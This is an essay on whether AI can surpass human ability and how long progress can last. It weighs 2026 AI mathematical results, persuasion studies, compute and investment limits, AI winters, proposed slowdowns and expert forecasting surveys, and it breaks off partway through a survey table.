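Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Mathematicians had proved that at least two fifths of the zeros are on the line, checked more than ten trillion of them by computer, and proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system.

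On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement and had run the proof through several independent checking programs.

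Alpöge contributed a great deal. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He says Claude then made dozens of advances that left him in awe, and "far outpaced" him near the end. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert, whereas most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. In August, Anthropic had reported an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function.

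The proof shows that an expert and an AI together can go beyond what mathematicians had managed in 167 years. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. People might eventually have found a proof on their own. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has a 940-page draft of a different proof, although Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

The comparison with 167 years of work matters because a profession can do things that none of its members could do alone. In *Satori Before Singularity*, his commentary on Chalmers, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan imagined a society of human-level minds with ample resources and asked whether AI+ could get past any limit that such a society reached. He gave a qualified yes. Proving a theorem that the whole profession had failed to prove is a small step toward passing such a limit, and is much harder than outdoing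 one mathematician.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and matrix multiplication

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence about AI working alone. The hypothesis concerns the puzzle of whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position.

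Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 100 switches have about 10³⁰. People have found shortcuts that reduce the number of steps to roughly 1.31ⁿ for *n* switches. That is several hundred billion steps for 100 switches, but the number still grows exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this would be true of any method.

Two companies' models found methods whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with finding the central algorithm without human input. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that, after its model's discovery, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding and publishing the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, so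 the group rewrote it.

AI outdid people at discovering what is possible in principle, but the result so far doesn't help anyone who designs chips or timetables solve a puzzle faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

In matrix multiplication, people were fairly close to a ceiling. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers lowered it to about 2.37. Many expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI method with an exponent of 2.25. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication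 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Outside researchers have independently proved the faster method.

This limit applies to any intelligence, so even an AI a thousand times more capable than today's could not get the exponent below 2.25. The exponent could fall by 0.75 in total, and people had already lowered it by 0.63, or 84% of the possible reduction. The ceiling was therefore only slightly above human achievement. Greater intelligence will help much more with some problems than with others, depending on how much room people have left for improvement.

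### Persuasion

Most human work, unlike mathematics, has no proof checkers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a more ordinary task for AI, persuading people. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

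This compares AI directly with experts at something people have practised for thousands of years, which weakens the suggestion that AI can pass people only in abstract subjects. But persuasion, like mathematics, can have a quick and clear measure of success, in this case a donation. A canvasser's whole job is harder to measure, since it also includes finding supporters and keeping them for years.

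### Solving problems and understanding them

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies' race to solve famous problems harms mathematics.

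The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came two months later, fits their description well. Mathematicians know it is correct, but nobody can yet explain it. Torres says written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao had said in a March interview, quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), that people prize the problem partly because solving it should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may well contain both, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. Until they do, its length and rough state make it hard to say how much it has added to mathematicians' understanding.

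The objection is a good reason not to say that AI has surpassed mathematicians at mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians also explain ideas and choose which questions deserve attention, and AI's record on both is much weaker. But the objection does not support a ceiling on ability. The claim that a learner cannot exceed its teachers was about ability, and it has turned out to be wrong for proving theorems.

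### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues against the much bolder claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that growth will keep accelerating afterwards. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research.

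Chalmers argued that returns would not diminish much, because small differences between designers lead to large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers. Both points are right, and they leave Chalmers with little evidence that AI far above human level would follow quickly.

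Diminishing returns are a much weaker objection to AI+. Suppose that the first AI to surpass humans is 10% more intelligent than they are, and that each later generation brings half the percentage gain of the one before, so 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but AI approaches a ceiling about 21% above human level. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

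His evidence that intelligence grows slowly also depends on the scale used to measure it. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs. These ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already warned that an argument about growth can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

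### The limits of human knowledge

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts the ceiling much closer to human level. Its author argues that AI has already read most of what people know and can only learn more through experiments in the world, which take time. A person with an IQ of 150 who grew up in a rainforest would be very good at identifying plants but not suddenly discover quantum physics. Self-play works for chess because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but nobody can simulate the world that well, which is why robots trained in simulation often fall over in a real room. The author expects growth to flatten once AI reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". AI would then be something like a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows.

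This is a good account of why some fields are harder for AI than others. The 2026 results fit it better than one might expect, since a proof needs no experiment. But the proposed ceiling is far above any actual person. Nobody has ever known all of both medicine and engineering, and a machine that did would pass TED-AI on most subjects without discovering anything new.

The post is also right that growth usually follows an S-shaped curve. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model of population growth, which implied that the number of people on Earth would become infinite by 2026. But we can learn very little from the early part of an S-curve about where it will level off. Suppose an AI starts at 1% of human ability and initially doubles its ability every year. The table compares a curve that levels off at human ability with one that levels off at ten times human ability.

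| Year | Limit at human level | Limit at ten times human level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 16% |
| 6 | 39% | 60% |
| 7 | 56% | 114% |
| 10 | 91% | 506% |

After four years, the difference between the two AIs would be too small to measure reliably. Three years later, one would have passed people and the other would be about halfway to human level. So knowing that growth must end somewhere is no reason to expect it to end at human level. One commenter under the post also expected an S-curve, but one that levels off far above human ability.

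### Uneven ability

AI is still worse than people at a lot of ordinary work. None of the models in Epoch AI's November trial met its standard for an employee, OpenAI's staff complained about their agents' research judgment, and robot hands remain clumsy. Surpassing people at one task has never guaranteed success at another, even a similar one. Chess and Go are both two-player board games with simple rules and no hidden information, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 and no program beat a top Go professional on equal terms until 2016.

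Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams considers the possibility that such skill does not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible because wedding planning is hard to test. A proof checker can grade thousands of attempts in a day, but each wedding happens once and guests disagree about how it went, so AI would have much less feedback to learn from.

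Fields where AI has passed people are also a biased sample. Companies worked on chess, mathematics and code because a machine could score the results, and journalists report the successes. If AI beat the best people at 20 tasks chosen this way, that would not show that it will soon beat them at 20 tasks chosen at random from the working day. Estimating how close AI is to human level at most tasks requires trials like Epoch AI's, which start from the work people do.

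The successes still count against general arguments for a ceiling. Anyone who says that AI cannot exceed people because it learned from them has to explain the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The narrower claim that AI cannot exceed people at tasks where it can learn only from people is consistent with everything that happened in 2026.

### Crossing the human range

A forecaster who believes in a ceiling at human level will expect progress to slow as AI approaches it, and will expect AI to match top experts much later than it matches average workers. If there is no ceiling, the time between those two milestones depends only on how wide the range of human ability is and how fast AI improves.

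Chess programs took about 30 years to go from amateur to world champion level. Mac Hack played like an ordinary tournament amateur in 1967, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Go programs went from strong amateur play to beating a top professional in about four years. Progress in computer chess did not slow down when programs reached the champion's level, and the best ones are now so far ahead that a serious match against a person would be pointless.

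Progress could still slow at human level in work that AI learns mainly by imitation. A model can learn much of what makes a good manager by reading what managers have written, but to improve further it may need results from real companies, which arrive slowly. In programming, by contrast, tests on the code provide new information at every level of skill. A stall at human level is therefore much more plausible in management than in programming, and AI research involves a good deal of both.

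## Whether progress can be sustained for decades

A stall just below human level would make a forecast for 2030 wrong, but it would matter much less to a forecast for 2300 if research eventually recovered. Over centuries, the total chance of success depends mostly on how long the yearly chance lasts, since even a large yearly chance adds up to surprisingly little if it fades.

### Speed and duration

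If human-level AI has a 1% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, it has a 63% chance of arriving within a century. If the annual chance is 5%, that rises to over 99%. But if the 5% comes from an investment boom that ends after five years, and the annual chance then falls to 0.5%, the chance of arrival within a century is only 1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.995⁹⁵, or 52%.

| Hazard rate | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Within 300 years |
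|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 5% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% every year | 23% | 64% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% for five years, then 0.5% | 23% | 28% | 52% | 82% |
| 5% for five years, then nothing | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |

The boom followed by a slump gives better odds than the steady 1% for about 45 years, and worse odds after that. Five years at 5% add only about as much to the odds as 25 years at 1%.

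A forecaster might expect the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI to fall because money, computing power or ideas will run short. Even if research continues at the same pace, each year without success is some evidence that the problem is harder than it looked, which also lowers the estimate for the next year.

### If breakthroughs become rarer

With five breakthroughs to go at a steady one per decade, the chance of getting them all within a century is 97%. Suppose instead that the rate starts at one per decade and declines continuously by 2% a year, so that it halves about every 35 years. The number expected over all future time is the starting rate divided by the rate of decline, 0.1/0.02, which is five. The chance of getting at least five is

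1 − e^(−5) × (1 + 5 + 5²/2! + 5³/3! + 5⁴/4!)

or about 56%. In the remaining 44% of cases the fifth breakthrough never comes, however long people wait.

| Yearly decline in the rate | Breakthroughs expected, ever | Chance of ever getting five | Chance of ever getting ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 97% | 54% |
| 2% | 5 | 56% | 3% |
| 4% | 2.5 | 11% | 0.03% |

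Doubling the starting rate raises the total by as much as halving the decline does. People can observe the present rate, at least roughly, but a slow decline is almost invisible, so recent progress is poor evidence about how long progress will last. After ten years, a rate that declines by 1% a year is at 90% of its starting value, and one that declines by 4% is at 67%. With about one breakthrough a decade, nobody could tell these apart, although five breakthroughs are almost certain with the 1% decline and unlikely with the 4% decline.

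### What 70 years without success imply

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, examined what a forecaster can predict while knowing almost nothing about AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Each year this person hears how much AI research people have done and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson used "AGI" for programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

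He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days, the rule gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2). Applied to 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about 20% over 16 years.

Davidson rejected this result because Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the figure to 99%.

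His solution was to choose a more sensible first-year chance, *f*. In the simplest version of the method, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is

1/(*n* + 1/*f*)

Davidson's central value for *f* is 1/300. After 70 failed years since 1956, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370. The chance of failing next year is 369/370, the year after that 370/371, and so on. Almost everything cancels when these fractions are multiplied, so the chance of failing for *m* more years is 369/(369 + *m*). The chance of AGI is therefore 17% in the next 74 years, to 2100, and 45% in the next 300.

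| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance for the next year | Within 74 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 51% | 81% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 30% | 64% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 17% | 45% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 6% | 22% |

In this model, seventy years of failure have reduced the yearly chance of developing AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370. That gives little support to the argument, which people sometimes make, that AGI must be remote because researchers have tried for so long. As Davidson points out, a very low forecast has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

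The choice of *f* therefore matters most, but there is little evidence to guide it. Davidson looked at comparable projects, including 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that took a median of 75 years. That median alone would imply a value of about 1/76. But the list includes only successes, and he preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all his arguments for this range fairly weak.

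Davidson's published estimates also count research in other ways. If each year is one attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. If attempts depend on the total amount of work researchers have done, it is 8%, and if they depend on the computing power used to train the largest systems, it is 15%. The last two figures are higher because he expected research work and computing power to grow quickly, so each year would include more attempts. He combined the methods, gave a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI can never happen, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1–18% by 2036 and 5–35% by 2100.

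A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI was or give it a sensible probability. Real research is not a series of identical trials. Davidson tested a more realistic version, in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades its yearly probability of AGI was within a factor of two of the simple version's.

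More seriously, the method ignores how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the AI of the time was far from AGI. By December 2026 the same omission makes them too low, because the isolated forecaster would not know that AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis or that it was speeding up its own development. The method is still useful for showing that knowing only that people have been trying for 70 years, and will keep trying for another 300, does not justify the confidence Chalmers expressed.

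### Computing power and money

Davidson's higher estimates depend on inputs that keep growing. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. It examined four possible limits: electricity, chips, training data and delays inside very large clusters. It concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model using about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, and that electricity and chips were the tightest limits. A 2025 follow-up, *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?*, put the investment needed in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Both studies cover the period to 2030, so neither is evidence that such growth could last for decades.

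Data centres' electricity use is already growing much more slowly than computing power. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres' demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* put the total at 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected slightly less, a rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. In its November outlook, the IEA also warned of delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

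The electricity used for AI will grow faster than the total. Suppose it grows fivefold in five years and chips become 40% more efficient every year. Developers would then have about 27 times as much computing power as they started with, compared with about 1,000 times if computing power grew fourfold each year. A company can make up some of the difference by putting more of its chips into a single training run, but only until it is using nearly all of them.

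Spending has a limit too. According to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, the IEA put capital spending by the largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. If it kept rising by 75% a year, it would reach about $6.6 trillion in 2030, more than Germany's annual output, and about $108 trillion in 2035, close to the world's current annual output. Growth has to slow well before then, and it could slow much sooner if investors lose confidence. The IEA notes that the pace of construction depends on market sentiment and expected returns from AI.

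Better algorithms can compensate for some of this. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance with a language model had been halving about every eight months, which is equivalent to multiplying the available computing power by 2.8 each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual computing power, this increases effective computing power about 11 times a year. If actual growth fell to 27-fold over five years and algorithms kept improving as before, effective computing power would grow about 5.5 times a year, doubling about 70% as often. Progress would probably slow by more than that, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

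In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected a similarly moderate effect. Their group's scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Actual progress on the measures they tracked was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At the slower pace, the same transition would have started in late 2027 and ended in mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, before counting any help from automated research. They also estimated that, as of February, no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They were very unsure of this, but if they were right, AI improved a great deal that year without substantially larger training runs.

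### Researchers and ideas

Progress also depends on the number of researchers and how productive each one is. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measured both across a range of industries, products and firms, and found research effort rising and research productivity falling throughout. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

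Eighteenfold growth over roughly four decades means the effort needed doubled about every ten years. If AI research followed the same pattern, maintaining a steady pace for a century would take about 1,000 times as many researchers. A field that began with 10,000 people would need about ten million, roughly as many researchers as the world now has in all subjects. Another century would require about ten billion, more than the world's current population.

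Slower growth in the workforce would not stop research, however, because the remaining easy ideas last longer when discovery slows down. Suppose a field needs to double its staff every decade to keep up its pace, but the staff stops growing. In a simple model where difficulty depends only on past progress, the pace halves after about 14 years, takes another 29 to halve again, and is still about an eighth of its original level after a century. If the pace halved every ten years instead, it would be down to a thousandth by then. The fixed total in the model of declining breakthroughs therefore looks too pessimistic, because the rate in that model keeps falling by 2% a year even if nobody discovers anything.

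The economics site Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned how Bloom and colleagues measured progress. They count every doubling of the transistors on a chip as equal progress, whether it adds a thousand transistors or a billion. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, today's researchers would look far more productive than those of the 1970s. For AI, doublings are probably the better unit, since equal gains in a language model's performance have tended to require multiplying computing power by the same factor. But nobody knows how many doublings separate present AI from HLMI, and if the number is small, a long-run decline in research productivity will hardly matter.

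### Human-level AI by about 2030, or much later

The limits on inputs have led some forecasters to expect human-level AI either quite soon or after a long delay. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made a well-known version of the argument in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025):

1. AI has improved quickly because computing power, spending and research staff have all grown very quickly.
2. They cannot keep growing at that rate much beyond 2030.
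3. So each year before then explores more new ground than each year afterwards.
4. If AI has not reached human level by about 2030, the chance of reaching it in any later year will be lower.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power has a 10% chance of being enough for human-level AI. If computing power grows fourfold each year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and the chance of reaching human-level AI in a given year, if it hasn't been reached already, is 6%. If growth slows to 30% a year, a tenfold increase takes almost nine years and the yearly chance drops to 1.2%.

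In August, Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Automated Coder, which show how differently people judge this. Each yearly hazard below is the average implied by that forecaster's dates.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Hazard before the median | Hazard after the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 51% a year | 49% a year |
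| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 25% a year | 7% a year |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 20% a year | 4% a year |

Lifland's hazard falls to a fifth of its earlier level, while Kokotajlo's hardly changes. The milestone covers only coding. All three assumed that companies would move as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown cannot explain Lifland's long tail.

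A forecaster's hazard can fall even if they don't expect research to slow. Lifland, for example, may be unsure whether coding is nearly automated or AI lacks something important. If coding is still not automated in 2035, the second possibility will look much more likely, so his estimate for the following year will be low even if spending is still growing. The probability from Davidson's formula falls with each year without success for the same reason.

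Fourfold growth cannot last for decades, so the argument is sound, but "much later" need not mean centuries later. In the example above, a hazard of 1.2% a year still gives a 57% chance within 70 years. Developers could also keep running experiments on the chips they had already bought after spending stopped rising. The argument gives a strong reason to expect slower progress in the 2030s if AI is still below human level, but only a weak reason to expect a wait of centuries.

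### Could automated research make up the difference?

Companies cannot double the number of human researchers every decade forever, but they can run as many copies of an AI researcher as their chips allow. If computing power grew by only 30% a year, it would double in less than three years, much faster than the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law doubles. AI that could do research would therefore let progress continue for a very long time without explosive growth in anything else. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that AI has already begun to make up for limits on staff.

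AI systems that do research cannot replace electricity, and they would compete with their own experiments for chips. They could help indirectly by designing more efficient chips or earning money to buy more. Data could also limit progress. Forethought's page on Tom Davidson's recent work lists a 2026 article arguing that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

This solution depends on AI first becoming a good enough researcher. If it does so before 2030, slower growth in spending may have little noticeable effect. If it is still slightly short of that level when spending growth slows, people will have to supply the remaining ideas at the slower pace that Bloom and colleagues describe. A small difference in what AI can do in 2030 could therefore shift the arrival of human-level AI by decades.

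### AI winters

AI research has been through two long slumps, known as AI winters, which are the closest we have to a record of what happens when interest fades. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not delivered what its supporters had promised, and the government cut most of its support. The American military, the field's largest funder, also cut back during the 1970s. Funding recovered in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. A second winter followed and lasted into the 1990s.

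Both AI winters followed broken promises, but neither stopped research completely. In 1989, during the second winter, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, an early success for the methods that now dominate the field.

On a very pessimistic assumption, AI winters will take up a quarter of all future years and stop all progress while they last. If human-level AI has a 1% chance of arriving in each other year, given that it hasn't already, the chance of reaching it is 53% within a century and 90% within three, compared with 63% and 95% without winters. Over centuries, repeated interruptions lower the chance far less than one permanent decline in progress would.

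A third AI winter could still come, most likely if the data centres on which companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars do not pay for themselves. It would delay the milestones that people now expect in 2027 or 2028. But AI companies now have paying customers, while researchers in 1973 depended on a few government agencies. Even if a crash halved spending on AI, that spending would still be far higher than it was in 2020.

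### War and the supply of chips

War can interrupt research without ending it. The 2026 war in the Middle East disrupted gas supplies and made electricity more expensive to generate in many regions. Even so, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecast that the world would use 3.6% more electricity that year, partly because of data centres. A large war can also speed up a technology that armies want. Britain and the United States built some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War to break codes and calculate the paths of shells.

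A war over Taiwan would be much worse for AI, because factories there make nearly all of the most advanced chips. New factories take years to build and depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. If losing Taiwan's factories stopped all progress for ten years, and the hazard were 1% a year in the other years, the chance of human-level AI within a century would fall from 63% to 60%. Sarma and colleagues use a Taiwan crisis as an example of an event that governments should plan for even if they think it unlikely.

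The speed of research matters even over the long run if a disaster could end research for good, because slower research leaves more time for one to happen. If the yearly chance of success is *h* and the yearly chance of such a disaster is *d*, the chance that success ever comes is roughly *h*/(*h* + *d*). With *d* at 0.1%, that chance is 91% if *h* is 1%, but only 50% if *h* is 0.1%.

Few disasters would be that final. Even a nuclear war that destroyed most industry would probably leave survivors with books and the knowledge that computers had once worked, although rebuilding a chip industry could take a century or more. Chalmers's premise excludes such cases as defeaters, but a forecaster who wants an unconditional probability has to count them.

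### Deliberate slowdowns

Chalmers thought people's choices were more likely than disasters to interrupt AI research, but until 2026 the leading companies showed little sign of choosing to slow down. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The statement said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry, including his own company, Anthropic, to improve its models more slowly.

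US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause that month. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The cadets and staff at West Point had given Chalmers much the same reason years earlier.

Anthropic did slow down slightly. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. Amodei suggested that the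 law should require 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these measures would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until SAR and 4 weeks until TED-AI |
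| 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months until SAR and 3.5–5 months until TED-AI |

The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and pretraining can use whatever the staff have learned by the time it starts in January. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the resulting delay is slightly too low, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be under a month.

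*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day period by 126 days. The delays are this small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses share a model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

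Some people doubted that the announcement meant much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it might have done anyway. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but after seeing the details he thought the figure was closer to 85.

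Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year on its own would therefore lose its lead and delay the rest of the world by much less than a year.

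A long delay would need an agreement between governments. The AI Futures Project proposed one in July that would postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the two countries agreed, forecasts of TED-AI before 2028 would be wrong whatever the state of the technology. Forecasts for later centuries would barely change. If human-level AI had a 1% chance of arriving each year, stopping all progress for 14 years would lower the chance of reaching it within a century only from 63% to 58%.

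Only a ban that lasted for generations would change the long-range forecast much. Such a ban is possible, since many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. But few people badly want to clone themselves, whereas companies and armies have strong reasons to want better AI. A ban on human-level AI would also have to survive every change of government while better chips and algorithms made it cheaper to break. Banning research on chips and algorithms as well would make the ban harder to evade, but governments would have to give up many other uses of computing.

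## What expert surveys say, and how earlier forecasts turned out

People who survey AI experts usually ask them to ignore bans, wars and other interruptions. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts set the same condition when it asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The resulting dates are therefore estimates of how long the research would take if it continued without major disruption.

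The condition that there be no "negative" disruption may exclude more now than it did then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. The two questions differ, so the figures don't measure a trend. It is also unclear whether respondents who want a slowdown would count it as a "negative" disruption.

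### The surveys compared

Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. The recipients came from four groups, which were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group and 10% in the Greek group. Their milestone was a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Like AI Impacts, they called this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but their version is much easier to reach because AI Impacts' version covers every task.

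AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were almost identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which makes the answers comparable over time. In 2023, 15% of those contacted took part. Grace and colleagues checked whether people with unusual opinions were more likely to respond and found no large effect. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so most were experts on AI but not on this question.

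AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and released the results in 2026. The newest figures on AGI come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answered in April and May 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
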